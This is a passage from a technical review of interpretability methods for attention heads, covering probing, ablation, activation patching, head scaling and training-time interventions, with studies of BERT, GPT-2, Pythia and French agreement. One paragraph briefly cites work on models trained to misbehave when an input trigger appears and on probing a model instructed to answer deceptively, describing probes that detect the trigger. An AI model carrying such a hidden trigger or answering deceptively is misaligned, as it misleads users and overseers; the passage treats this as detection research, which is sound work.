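More recent studies have used the same vectors to measure both whether information is present and whether it has a causal effect. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied hierarchies of concepts, such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. They computed a direction in the model's vectors for each parent concept. To test whether the parent could be decoded, they checked whether the correct parent's direction best matched the vector for a word such as "Paris". To measure causal effect, they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether the model then preferred "Germany" as the continuation of "Paris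 is part of".

| Model and domain | Decoding accuracy | Successful steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, organisations | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, persons | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, research topics | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 14B, persons | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 14B, organisms | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Steering with the learned directions often worked. In Llama 3.1 8B, they had a success rate of 0.56, compared with 0.0014 for random directions of the same length, so the size of the change alone does not explain the effect. But decoding accuracy poorly predicted when steering would work. Directions learned in one domain could often decode parents in another but hardly steered the model there. The low scores for Qwen3 14B show that these directions only weakly affect its answers. The model may still use the same hierarchy through directions that the method missed.

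In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied one probe that detects whether a factual statement is true from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, while the model is under instructions to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a vector as a weighted sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligns with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer is to each one. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

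They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features best aligned with the probe changed its reading more than those high in both rankings, but changed half as many of the model's answers. Part of the reason is that feature $i$ contributes $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$ to the probe's reading, where $f_i$ is the feature's activation, $d_i$ is its direction and $w$ is the probe's weight vector. A well-aligned feature that is rarely active therefore contributes little. Ranking features by alignment alone is like ranking words by attention weight while ignoring the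 vectors that the weights multiply.

The title overstates these results. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect behaviour. Once Tiwari and colleagues took activation into account as well as weight, the features that contributed most to the probe were the ones that changed the most answers. The model therefore used the information the probe found, at least for this one probe in one layer of one model, but it would have been a mistake to treat the features with the largest probe weights as the causes of its answers. Popovič and Färber's scores for attention heads avoid that mistake because they multiply each weight by its input.

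### What presence is good for

Probing is still useful when all that matters is whether the information is present. Barez and colleagues give the example of auditing a model for sensitive information, which someone could extract whether or not the model uses it. They also describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the input. A linear probe ranked inputs with the trigger above inputs without it more than 99% of the time. Such a detector works as long as the signal is present, even if the signal does not help cause the behaviour. Ravichander and colleagues add that presence matters when another system will receive the vectors as input, because that system may use information that the original model did not.

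In the study of attention heads, probes are mainly useful for choosing what to test. Intervening on every combination of BERT-base's 144 attention heads is impossible, and probe scores can suggest where to begin. Researchers will choose better if they also consider how easily a probe learns the property. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues (2021) in which models' predictions tended to follow the properties that were easier to extract, as measured by description length.

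Another option is to turn the probe around. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, introduced an "encoding probe", which predicts the model's vectors from known features of the text. It is a linear regression, and its score is the share of the variance in the vectors that it fails to explain, $\text{UV} = 1 - R^2$. To measure what a set of features $k$ contributes, they leave it out and fit the regression again:

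$$\text{contribution}_k = \text{UV}(\text{all features except } k) - \text{UV}(\text{all features})$$

Measuring each property's contribution with a regression puts different properties on one scale, which ordinary probe accuracies do not, and accounts for correlations between them. If parts of speech add nothing once the regression includes word identity, their contribution is zero, even if an ordinary probe can decode them easily.

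Shen and colleagues applied the method to BERT and to models of speech. In BERT, word vectors contributed more than syntactic features, but the syntactic features also made a separate contribution. They take this as evidence that BERT encodes syntax beyond what individual words explain. However, their syntactic features included word position and sentence length as well as parts of speech, dependency labels and tree depth. BERT receives position as part of its input, so some of the "syntactic" contribution may not reflect grammar. Moving position and length into a separate set would show whether this is the case.

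After a speech model was fine-tuned to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still recognise speech sounds from the model's top layers well above the baseline, but features describing those sounds explained almost none of the variance in the vectors.

The method could also help describe a single attention head. A researcher could predict the head's output at each word from the word itself, its governor and its dependency label, then compare how much each contributes. If the governor contributed most, the head would mainly be moving information from governors to their dependents. But Shen and colleagues stress that their method is observational too. Later layers may ignore a property that accounts for most of a vector's variance and rely on one that accounts for very little.

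## Testing use by changing what a head does

If a model uses the information an attention head carries, changing the head's output should change the model's predictions. Such an intervention can show that the head is necessary (the behaviour gets worse without it), that it is sufficient (its normal output restores the behaviour when the model has the wrong input), or that it pushes the prediction in a particular direction. Removing a whole head is the oldest and crudest intervention.

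### Removing a head

Ablation replaces a head's output with a fixed vector, usually zero or the head's average output over a set of texts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits the output into its average $\mu$ and a part $\delta$ that depends on the text $x$:

$$o_i(x) = \mu + \delta_i(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta$.

The choice of replacement value matters because zero is rarely neutral. Suppose a head outputs 5 in one coordinate when the subject is plural and 4 when it is singular, and later layers pick the plural verb if the value is above 4.5. Setting the output to 0 makes every subject look singular rather than erasing the subject's number. The model then gets every singular pair right and every plural pair wrong. A researcher who tested only singular subjects would conclude that the head does nothing. Setting the output to its average of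 4.5 does remove the information.

Zero ablation can give later layers inputs unlike any in training. For this reason, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers to replace a head's output with its average over several texts or its output on another text. Both methods preserve whatever is constant across the chosen texts. If all the texts are questions, for example, mean ablation preserves the information that the text is a question. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead searches for the constant that least harms the model's performance, so that the remaining harm more plausibly comes from missing information.

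In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the study used zero ablation instead. The paper treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head when nothing replaces it.

### Pruning in 2019

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed one attention head at a time in an English-to-French translation model. They measured the effect in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely translations match human ones. Only eight of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder changed the score significantly when zeroed, and four of those changes were improvements. The largest drop was 0.53, from 36.05. With 96 tests at the 1% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result.

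They also removed all heads but one from a single layer. In a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the best head was enough, whichever layer they reduced. The translation model was less robust. Keeping only the best head in the last layer of attention from the decoder to the source sentence lowered its BLEU score by 13.56 points.

To remove heads from many layers at once, Michel and colleagues ranked them by an estimate of how much the loss $L$ would change without each head:

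$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| o^h(x) \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial o^h(x)} \right|$$

Without the absolute value, a head that helps on some texts and hurts on others could get a score near zero. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and BERT about 40%, before performance fell noticeably. Performance fell sharply after that, so a model that can do without any one of its heads can't necessarily do without most of them.

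BLEU on news articles is also a crude measure of grammar. A head that the model needs only for questions might barely affect the score, even if it is essential for them. Minimal pairs would show the damage much more clearly.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) first identified what heads do, then tested which heads survived pruning. They studied models that translate from English, each with 48 encoder heads. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight went to the same relative position at least 90% of the time, and syntactic if it found a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than a positional baseline. In a model trained on film subtitles, the best head found the verb for 84% of objects, compared with 46% for the baseline. In every model, one head in the first layer attended mainly to the rarest words in the sentence.

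They then multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ and continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h \left(1 - P(g_h = 0)\right)$$

Training left almost every gate fully open or fully closed. With 38 of the 48 heads gone, an English-Russian model lost only 0.15 BLEU, and the subtitle model lost 0.25 with just four heads left. The specialised heads went last. When 17 heads remained in the subtitle model, they still covered all the functions that Voita and colleagues had identified. (A review by Kadem and Zheng states that positional heads were among the least important in this study, but Voita and colleagues report the opposite.)

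Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while they pruned its heads, so the pruned model differed from the original. Some functions moved to other heads, and positional heads began to track syntax as well. Without retraining, Michel and colleagues lost about six BLEU points, falling to about 30, when they kept 20% of the heads in the encoder's or decoder's self-attention. Voita and colleagues kept a similar share of encoder heads and lost 0.15. The models and languages differ, but retraining probably accounts for much of this gap. The pruning result shows that a translation model can learn to work with few heads and that specialised ones are worth keeping, but not that the original model made no use of the 38 heads they pruned.

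### Compensation by other heads

A head may also look unimportant because other parts of the model make up for its loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this by comparing how much a head directly adds to the correct word's score with how much the score falls when the head is ablated. If the head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same phenomenon for whole layers, where ablating one attention layer causes another to have a larger effect.

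When researchers remove a head, heads that normally do something different can compensate for it. If they remove the heads in GPT-2 small that copy a name to the output, backup heads attend more to the name and raise its probability. But *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to two heads that normally lower the name's probability. These two heads attend less to the name once the copying heads are gone, so they lower its probability less.

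Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation generally works like this second case. They treat an intervention as a dose $\lambda$ of the signal that a component carries, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal from the opposite member of a pair. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the correct answer is then roughly a straight line:

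$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -2$ contributes −1 in the intact model, which counts against the correct answer. Without the signal, it contributes +1. This looks like backup behavior, although the component's response to the signal has not changed.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this mostly on individual neurons and similar small units in four models that judged whether statements were true or false. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The evidence for attention heads is more limited and comes from GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test fit the line, all with negative slopes.

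Their scale also puts a number on the problem with zero ablation. If $m$ is the midpoint between a unit's values for the two sentences of a pair, and $\Delta$ is its value for the other sentence minus its value for this one, then setting the unit to $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

In the invented agreement head, $m$ is 4.5, and for a plural subject $\Delta$ is 4 − 5 = −1. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0, as intended. Zero ablation gives −9, which is nine times the signal for a singular subject. Ahmad and colleagues found straight lines only for doses between −1 and 1, so their law doesn't predict what a model does at −9.

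Removing heads together can reveal compensation that single ablations miss. Rivière and Trott removed two heads, separately and together, that seemed to help with ambiguous nouns in layer 3 of the smallest Pythia model. One of them attends to the preceding word, whatever it is. Early in training, removing both heads damaged that layer's vectors much more than removing either one. By the end, removing the preceding-word head alone did nearly as much damage as removing both, so the model could depend heavily on a head that isn't specialized for modifiers.

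Compensation also makes it harder to compare attention heads with a model's feed-forward (MLP) blocks. Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, zeroed individual heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3 8B as it turned sentences into passives, questions and other forms, and measured how much the probability of the correct next token fell. MLP blocks accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention for 35%. Several heads contributed to each type of change, and no single head was a bottleneck.

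Those shares depend on how the effects are added up. If two heads can each replace the other, removing either one alone has no effect, so both count as zero in a sum of single ablations even if the model fails without the pair. Zeroing an MLP block, a much larger unit, removes everything it does at once. The 35% may therefore understate what attention contributes. The absence of a bottleneck is a firmer finding, though it also describes only single removals. Chen, Miller and colleagues also report that layers 24 to 32 produced 38% of the effect, a mild concentration given that those layers make up more than a quarter of the model.

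### Damage that is not specific

Suppose that removing a head lowers accuracy on agreement by ten points. The head may handle agreement, or it may do something that the model needs for every sentence. A common control is to remove randomly chosen heads and check that accuracy falls by less.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show that this control is too weak. For six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, they found the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most in five models. On most tasks, removing a task's own set did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and composition. They then removed the sets belonging to other tasks. With $\Delta_A^B$ as the loss of accuracy on task $A$ after removing the set for task $B$, and $n$ as the number of tasks, they computed

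$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

The average gap was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding the sets and 5.4 with another. Removing the parts for addition harmed a different task about as much as removing that task's own parts. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

The sets overlapped heavily, mostly in MLP blocks, so sets of attention heads alone might be more specific. But the same control is easy to apply to heads. If a head handles direct objects, removing it should hurt performance more on minimal pairs that depend on objects than on other pairs. It should also hurt performance on the object pairs more than removing a head that matters equally to the model overall.

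Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, made this kind of comparison for everyday causal reasoning. They found some neurons that respond to a problem's abstract structure and others that respond to its specific content. When they disturbed each group, they found that the content-sensitive neurons were disproportionately responsible for the match between the models' answers and people's. Both kinds of information were present, so a probe alone could not have shown which mattered more.

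### Blocking one attention link

A researcher can test only the link from an object to its verb by removing that link and leaving the rest of the head in place. This usually means setting the link's score $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. If the model then fails, the prediction depended on that link.

The softmax still makes the remaining weights sum to one, though, so blocking a link strengthens all the others. In the example from the start of this report, "mouse" gives 0.730 of its attention to "chased" and the head's output is (2.19, 0.40), a strong verb signal and a weak animal signal. With the link blocked, the other four exponentiated scores add up to 7.44. "Cat" and "mouse" now get a weight of 0.366 each, and the output becomes

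$$0.366 \times (0, 2) + 0.366 \times (0, 2) = (0,\ 1.46)$$

The verb signal is gone, but the animal signal has more than tripled, so either change could explain a different prediction from the model. Setting the weight to zero *after* the softmax gives (0, 0.40), which removes only the verb's contribution, but the weights then sum to 0.27, which never happens in normal use. Running both versions takes little compute, and an effect that appears in both is unlikely to come from the rescaling.

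If blocking a link makes no difference, the result is harder to interpret, because another head may carry the same information, or an earlier layer may already have copied it to "mouse" or to a neighbouring word. Blocking the link in every head of several layers closes more of these routes, but it no longer tests a single head.

### Patching from a minimal pair

Activation patching avoids arbitrary replacement values. The researcher runs the model on both sentences of a minimal pair and inserts a head's output from one run into the other. Whatever the sentences share stays the same, so the test concerns only how they differ.

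Patching can test whether a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, depending on the direction of the patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds only to "Nobel" followed by "Peace". An attention head brings information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where the neuron combines the two. Replacing the head's output with its output from a text without these words breaks the behaviour, so the head is necessary. But inserting the head's normal output into such a text does not restore the behaviour, because "Peace" is still missing, so only the neuron is sufficient by itself.

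The reverse happens when either of two heads can perform the function alone. Corrupting only one of them has no effect, but restoring either one is enough to recover the behavior. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss one of these two arrangements.

Patching can also replace a head's output for only one later component and leave it unchanged for the rest. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this variant as path patching. It can show which later head or MLP block uses the information. Although the inserted output comes from a real sentence, even ordinary patching may create an unusual combination of outputs, because one head's output reflects a different sentence from all the others.

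### Filler-gap dependencies in Pythia 1B

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) used patching to test whether different constructions rely on the same attention heads. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked" but comes before it. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after the verb the gap. The sentence can end after "liked", but with "that" in place of "who" it needs an object such as "her".

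They built minimal pairs for seven filler-gap constructions and eight constructions with negative polarity items, which are words like "any" and "ever" that need a context such as a negation or a question. They used pairs about capital cities as a control, because these depend on a fact instead of a syntactic link.

| Type | Sentence pair | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| Filler-gap, embedded question | The man knows **who / that** the teacher liked | . / her |
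| Filler-gap, cleft | It was **the man / clear** that the boss scared | . / him |
| Negative polarity, conditional | The host will sleep **if / while** the guest eats | any / some |
| Control | **Paris / Rome** is the capital of | France / Italy |

For each component, they swapped its output between the two sentences and measured how far the predictions moved. If $b$ and $s$ are the sentences, $y_b$ is the right next word for $b$, and $\tilde{p}(y_b \mid b \leftarrow s)$ is its probability when the model reads $b$ with the component's output from $s$, the score for one example is

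$$\text{odds} = \log\left( \frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_b \mid s)} \cdot \frac{\tilde{p}(y_b \mid s \leftarrow b)}{\tilde{p}(y_b \mid b \leftarrow s)} \right)$$

With invented probabilities, suppose a full stop has a probability of 0.40 after the "who" sentence and 0.05 after the "that" sentence. Swapping one head's output lowers the first to 0.20 and raises the second to 0.10. The score is

$$\log\left( \frac{0.40}{0.05} \times \frac{0.10}{0.20} \right) = \log 4 \approx 1.39$$

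A head with no effect would score $\log(8 \times 0.125) = 0$. If the swap completely exchanged the two probabilities, the score would be $\log 64 \approx 4.16$, so this head accounts for a third of the largest shift normally expected.

The score adds evidence of necessity to evidence of sufficiency. In the example, damaging the "who" sentence contributes $\log(0.40/0.20) = 0.69$, and repairing the "that" sentence contributes $\log(0.10/0.05) = 0.69$, for a total of 1.39. A head that lowered the first probability to 0.10 and left the second at 0.05 would also score 1.39, although it did not repair the "that" sentence at all. Reporting the two terms separately would distinguish these cases.

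In Pythia 1B, attention heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 (again counted from zero) stood out at the verb in the filler-gap constructions. The control pairs gave a different pattern. The effect of patching the whole residual stream at the verb also rose sharply around layer 7, which is consistent with these heads bringing information about the filler to the verb. MLP blocks seem to process the filler beforehand and prepare the output afterwards. The same three heads also had high scores on 20 natural sentences with embedded questions.

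A detector for the word "who" would not explain all of this, since the fillers in clefts and in sentences like "Actually, the kid the guest hated" are ordinary noun phrases. The filler-gap constructions also shared a few heads in larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models. During training, the scores for embedded questions were close to their final level by step 4,000, while those for pseudo-clefts ("Who the dancer is listening to is...") were still below theirs at step 10,000. Embedded questions are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts in an English treebank.

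Negative polarity items had no such common pattern. With "no", information moved to the last word in earlier layers than in other constructions, and the strongest components for conditionals differed from those for superlatives. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that these items depend on meaning as well as structure, in ways that vary between contexts. They judged similarity by comparing maps of the scores, without a statistic for how alike two maps are. This is enough to identify the three heads that recur across constructions, but the absence of a shared mechanism is less certain because a weaker common component could be hard to see on the maps.

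Kumon and Yanaka also tried a trained alternative, distributed alignment search (DAS). Instead of swapping a whole output, it learns one direction $a$, a vector of length one, and swaps only the part of the output $f$ that lies along it:

$$f_{\text{new}}(b) = f(b) + \left( f(s) \cdot a - f(b) \cdot a \right) a$$

Training adjusts $a$ until the swap produces the word that fits the other sentence. This often worked on test sentences with the same vocabulary, but the learned directions failed to generalise to sentences built from new words. Ordinary patching, which involves no training, gave consistent scores on both sets. The second set also used a different sentence template, so the new vocabulary may not be the only cause of the failure. DAS did better on the outputs of individual heads than elsewhere, but its scores there still fell on the new sentences. Like a probe, a trained intervention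 can fit its examples instead of the model's mechanism, so it needs to be tested on different material.

### Scaling a head's output

Multiplying a head's output by a factor $\alpha$ shows whether the head raises or lowers accuracy. Zero ablation is the special case $\alpha = 0$, while values near 1 disturb the model much less. If accuracy rises steadily with $\alpha$, the head supports the correct answer in the range tested.

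Kumon and Yanaka scaled heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 of Pythia 1B together, by factors from 0.8 to 1.5, and tested the model on BLiMP. They used only pairs whose sentences had the same number of tokens, since length differences can distort the comparison of probabilities. Larger factors improved or maintained accuracy on the filler-gap sets. On most sets where the model was not already close to perfect, accuracy rose steadily as the factor increased from 0.8 to 1.5, though on one set 0.8 did better than 1.0. Accuracy also improved on types of gap that they had not used to find the heads, such as missing subjects.

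Kumon and Yanaka also report noticeable improvements in several BLiMP categories beyond filler-gap dependencies, including binding (which covers reflexive pronouns), quantifiers and negative polarity items. On subject-verb agreement, the gains came only from sentences where a phrase or clause containing another noun separates the subject from the verb. They conclude that the heads may serve hierarchical structure more generally. The agreement results fit this conclusion, and "filler-gap heads" would then be too narrow a label. Kumon and Yanaka do not report scaling three other heads by the same amount, which would show how much of the improvement depends on these particular heads.

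They repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 1B, using its own filler-gap heads, on HANS, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another and is designed so that models relying on shared words do poorly. Accuracy rose steadily with the factor, from 51.6% at 0.8 to 52.3% at 1.0, 53.5% at 1.2 and 54.9% at 1.5. Guessing scores 50%, however, so the model remained poor at the task.

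Scaling also changes more than the information of interest. If the invented agreement head outputs 5 for plural and 4 for singular, a factor of 1.5 gives 7.5 and 6. The difference grows from 1 to 1.5 as intended, but both values are above 4.5, the threshold at which later layers switch to the plural. Scaling only the deviation from the average, $\mu + \alpha(o - \mu)$, gives 5.25 and 3.75, which stay on opposite sides of the threshold.

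### Altering training

All these interventions act on a finished model, which Chen and colleagues argue can exaggerate a head's importance. A head may have been useful early in training, but other parts of the network later learned to cancel its output. For example, if the head adds 3 to some coordinate and a later component subtracts 3, the pair has no net effect. Removing only the head leaves −3, and the model gets worse although it would do fine without both.

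They therefore intervened on training itself. They trained BERT models with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma_{ij}$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the ordinary loss for filling in masked words, $D(i)$ contains the dependents of word $i$ according to an automatic parser, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ discourages attention along grammatical links and a negative one encourages it. These were the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs each:

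| Attention along grammatical links | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

The drop to 67% on BLiMP when syntactic attention was discouraged probably has something to do with syntactic attention, and not only with the whole model getting worse. The model with encouraged syntactic attention (second row) was the worst of the four at predicting words, yet it did as well on grammar as the normal one, so general quality doesn't determine the BLiMP score.

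Chen and colleagues go further and call syntactic attention necessary for grammatical ability. That seems too strong given the average scores. Guessing gives 50%, so the normal model scores 24 points above chance and the suppressed model 17, about 70% of the normal model's advantage. Chen and colleagues also note that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities. Syntactic attention helps BERT learn grammar, and some grammatical phenomena may depend on it.

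The effect of suppression also depended on its timing. Brief suppression at the start of training slightly improved word prediction, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. With prolonged suppression, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never occurred, even after the penalty ended. Results like these concern learning and cover attention to grammatical partners in all heads at once, so they cannot show whether a finished model uses a particular head.

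Aoyama and Wilcox tried both approaches on decoders, but measured behaviour by how well a model's word probabilities predict how long people take to read each word. This fit improves early in training and then often gets worse, at about the time specialised attention heads appear. If those heads caused the decline, removing them from a trained model should improve the fit.

Aoyama and Wilcox removed each head in turn from five models at five stages of training, and correlated the effect with how syntactic the head's attention was, or how strongly it behaved like an induction head. In their smallest Pythia model, at two billion tokens, induction behaviour had a correlation of 0.7 with the improvement from removing a head, measured on one collection of reading times. But the correlations generally had opposite signs in the GPT-2 and Pythia models, and more than half of the model checkpoints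 had no significant ones. Aoyama and Wilcox also report that none of the 200 correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.7, which across 48 heads has a p-value below one in a million under the usual test, when the correction requires only 0.00025. The conflicting signs are a better reason for their conclusion that specific heads cannot explain the decline.

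Changing the training gave a clearer result. In two-layer GPT-2 models, a penalty like Chen's lowered both the attention score and BLiMP accuracy, as it had in BERT. It also tended to improve the fit to human reading times, although in many cases some of the decline remained. Because the penalty had opposite effects on grammar and on the fit to reading times, a claim that syntactic attention matters to a model is incomplete unless the behaviour is specified. It is not known whether this holds for larger models, because Aoyama and Wilcox lacked the resources to train them.

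## When the methods disagree about a head

A treebank score, a probe and an intervention can each count for or against an attention head, so there are eight possible outcomes. In the table below, a head's attention pattern fits if its treebank score beats a positional baseline on the relation in question, and a probe succeeds if it beats its controls. An intervention matters if changing the head's output affects the model's results on the relevant minimal pairs more than changing the output of comparable heads does.

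| Pattern | Probe | Intervention | Likeliest explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits | Succeeds | Matters | The model uses information that the head carries along this link | Block only this link; try unrelated minimal pairs |
| Fits | Succeeds | No effect | Other components carry the same information, or accuracy is too coarse a measure | Measure probabilities; remove the head together with likely backups |
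| Fits | Fails | Matters | The head carries something else along this link | Patch between sentences that differ in one property at a time |
| Fits | Fails | No effect | The attended word has a short transformed vector, so little travels | Multiply weights by vector lengths |
| No fit | Succeeds | Matters | The information comes from a word that had already picked it up | Block links one by one to find the source |
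| No fit | Succeeds | No effect | The head copies what was already at that position | Probe the layer's input at the same position |
| No fit | Fails | Matters | The head does something the whole model needs | Test unrelated tasks; use mean ablation |
| No fit | Fails | No effect | The head has no such function in these sentences | Try other sentence types, then stop |

Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small describes a case close to the third row. Four attention heads in that model attend to a repeated name but mainly pass on where the name first appeared, so a probe for the name would miss most of what they do.

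*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes heads that probably belong in the seventh row. Removing any one of a few "universal heads" in the first layers of Llama and Qwen models damages performance on many tasks at once. One damaged model kept answering different programming problems with the same function for detecting prime numbers. One of these heads, in Llama 3.1 8B, attends overwhelmingly to the start marker. That pattern matches no grammatical relation, and the head's output should be nearly the same at every word, so a probe would find little information in it.

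### One invented head, tested step by step

Suppose a researcher suspects that an attention head in a decoder handles subject-verb agreement, and both methods support the idea. After "The cats near the dog", the model predicts the verb at the position of "dog", so the head should attend from there to "cats". In 71% of test sentences, the head attends most to the subject, whereas always picking the word at the best fixed distance finds the subject in only 38%. A probe on the head's output predicts the subject's number with 90% accuracy and high selectivity, while a probe on the layer's input at the same position reaches only 70%.

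The researcher then replaces the head's output with its average and tests the model on 500 minimal pairs. Errors rise from three to seven, which could well be chance, so for now the head belongs in the second row.

The next test for that row is to look at probabilities. The margin on a pair is

$$m = \log p(\text{right verb}) - \log p(\text{wrong verb})$$

Suppose the average margin falls from 5.0 to 4.4, so the odds in favour of the right verb fall from about 148:1 to 81:1. If the change varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error of the average change across 500 pairs is $1/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.045$, so chance cannot explain the drop. Accuracy barely reflects the drop because few pairs had margins near zero. If the margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the share below zero should rise only from 0.6% to 1.4%, or from about three pairs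 to seven.

The head moves to the first row if the effect is specific. For example, removing other heads in the same layer might lower the margin by 0.05 on average, and removing this one might lower it by only 0.1 on pairs that test determiners. If blocking the link from "dog" to "cats" then lowers the agreement margin by 0.5, most of the 0.6 depends on that link.

If the margin had stayed at 5.0, the researcher would next have removed the head together with another that has a similar attention pattern. If removing either head alone lowers the margin by less than 0.1 but removing both lowers it by 1.5, each head compensates when the other is removed.

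Rivière and Trott tested the attention pattern alone by setting the query and key matrices of their candidate heads to zero, which made the attention weights equal. They did the same to a control head that had looked less specialised but came from the same layer.

### Ablations that remove the wrong thing

The results in the intervention column can also be doubted. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited an existing program for ablating single heads in GPT-2 small and found that it removed a small part of every head instead. Code for an attention layer usually joins the weighted values of all 12 heads end to end, 64 numbers each, and multiplies the resulting 768 numbers by the output matrix. Each block of 64 belongs to one head until the multiplication, which mixes contributions from all the heads into every number. The program zeroed a block after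 that step.

Huang compared this method with a correct one on a task in which the model had to repeat a sequence of four words. The effects the two methods measured for the 144 "heads" had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A researcher using the faulty program could have filled in the whole third column of the table and learned almost nothing about individual heads.

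In the corrected ablation, Huang chose the top five heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. This effect is clear, but it is much less certain that the five heads are specific to copying. They mattered more for copying than for arithmetic, but the advantage over random heads had a p-value of 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger run. GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic problems right even before any heads were removed, so its accuracy on them could not have fallen.

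### French agreement, probed and masked

A good case of real disagreement comes from French, where a past participle agrees with its direct object if the object comes first. In "les chats que Noûr a adoptés" ("the cats that Noûr has adopted"), the participle "adoptés" is plural because of "chats". In "les chats que Noûr aime bien jouent" ("the cats that Noûr likes a lot play"), the main verb "jouent" is plural because of the same noun. The word strings look alike, but linguists analyse them differently. The participle gets its number through the relative pronoun "que", which stands for the cats and is the object of the clause, while the main verb agrees directly with its subject, without "que".

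Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2022), in *Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations*, trained five decoders on French Wikipedia and tested them on 68,497 sentences with participles and 27,582 with main verbs. The models chose the right form in 94.6% of the participle cases and 98.9% of the main-verb cases.

Li and colleagues then trained linear probes on the last layer to predict the number of the participle or verb from the other words. On words between the noun and the target, average accuracy was 92.3% for participles and 93.0% for verbs. On words before the noun, which a decoder processes without access to the noun, it was 58.6% and 59.5%. On a set of sentences with a fixed structure, the probes were almost perfect at every word in between, including "que". From these results alone, one would conclude that the model handles both kinds of agreement in the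 same way.

They also masked words by setting the attention weights on them to zero, but only while the model was predicting the participle or verb. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the "hard" sentences, only one of five simple rules, such as "agree with the closest noun", gives the right answer.

| Masked words | Participle, all | Participle, hard | Verb, all | Verb, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
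| None | 94.6 | 76.9 | 98.9 | 96.8 |
| *que* | 78.8 | 32.1 | 96.7 | 94.1 |
| The noun and its modifiers | 71.4 | 25.0 | 89.1 | 73.0 |
| Other words in between | 87.1 | 67.9 | 82.0 | 51.4 |

Masking "que" greatly lowers accuracy on hard participles but barely affects verbs, where the loss was at most 6.2 points at every level of difficulty. Masking alone would support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the model has two mechanisms. The probes show that "que" encodes the subject's number in both constructions, although the masking results alone might suggest that it doesn't in sentences with main verbs. The model uses this information directly mainly for the participle.

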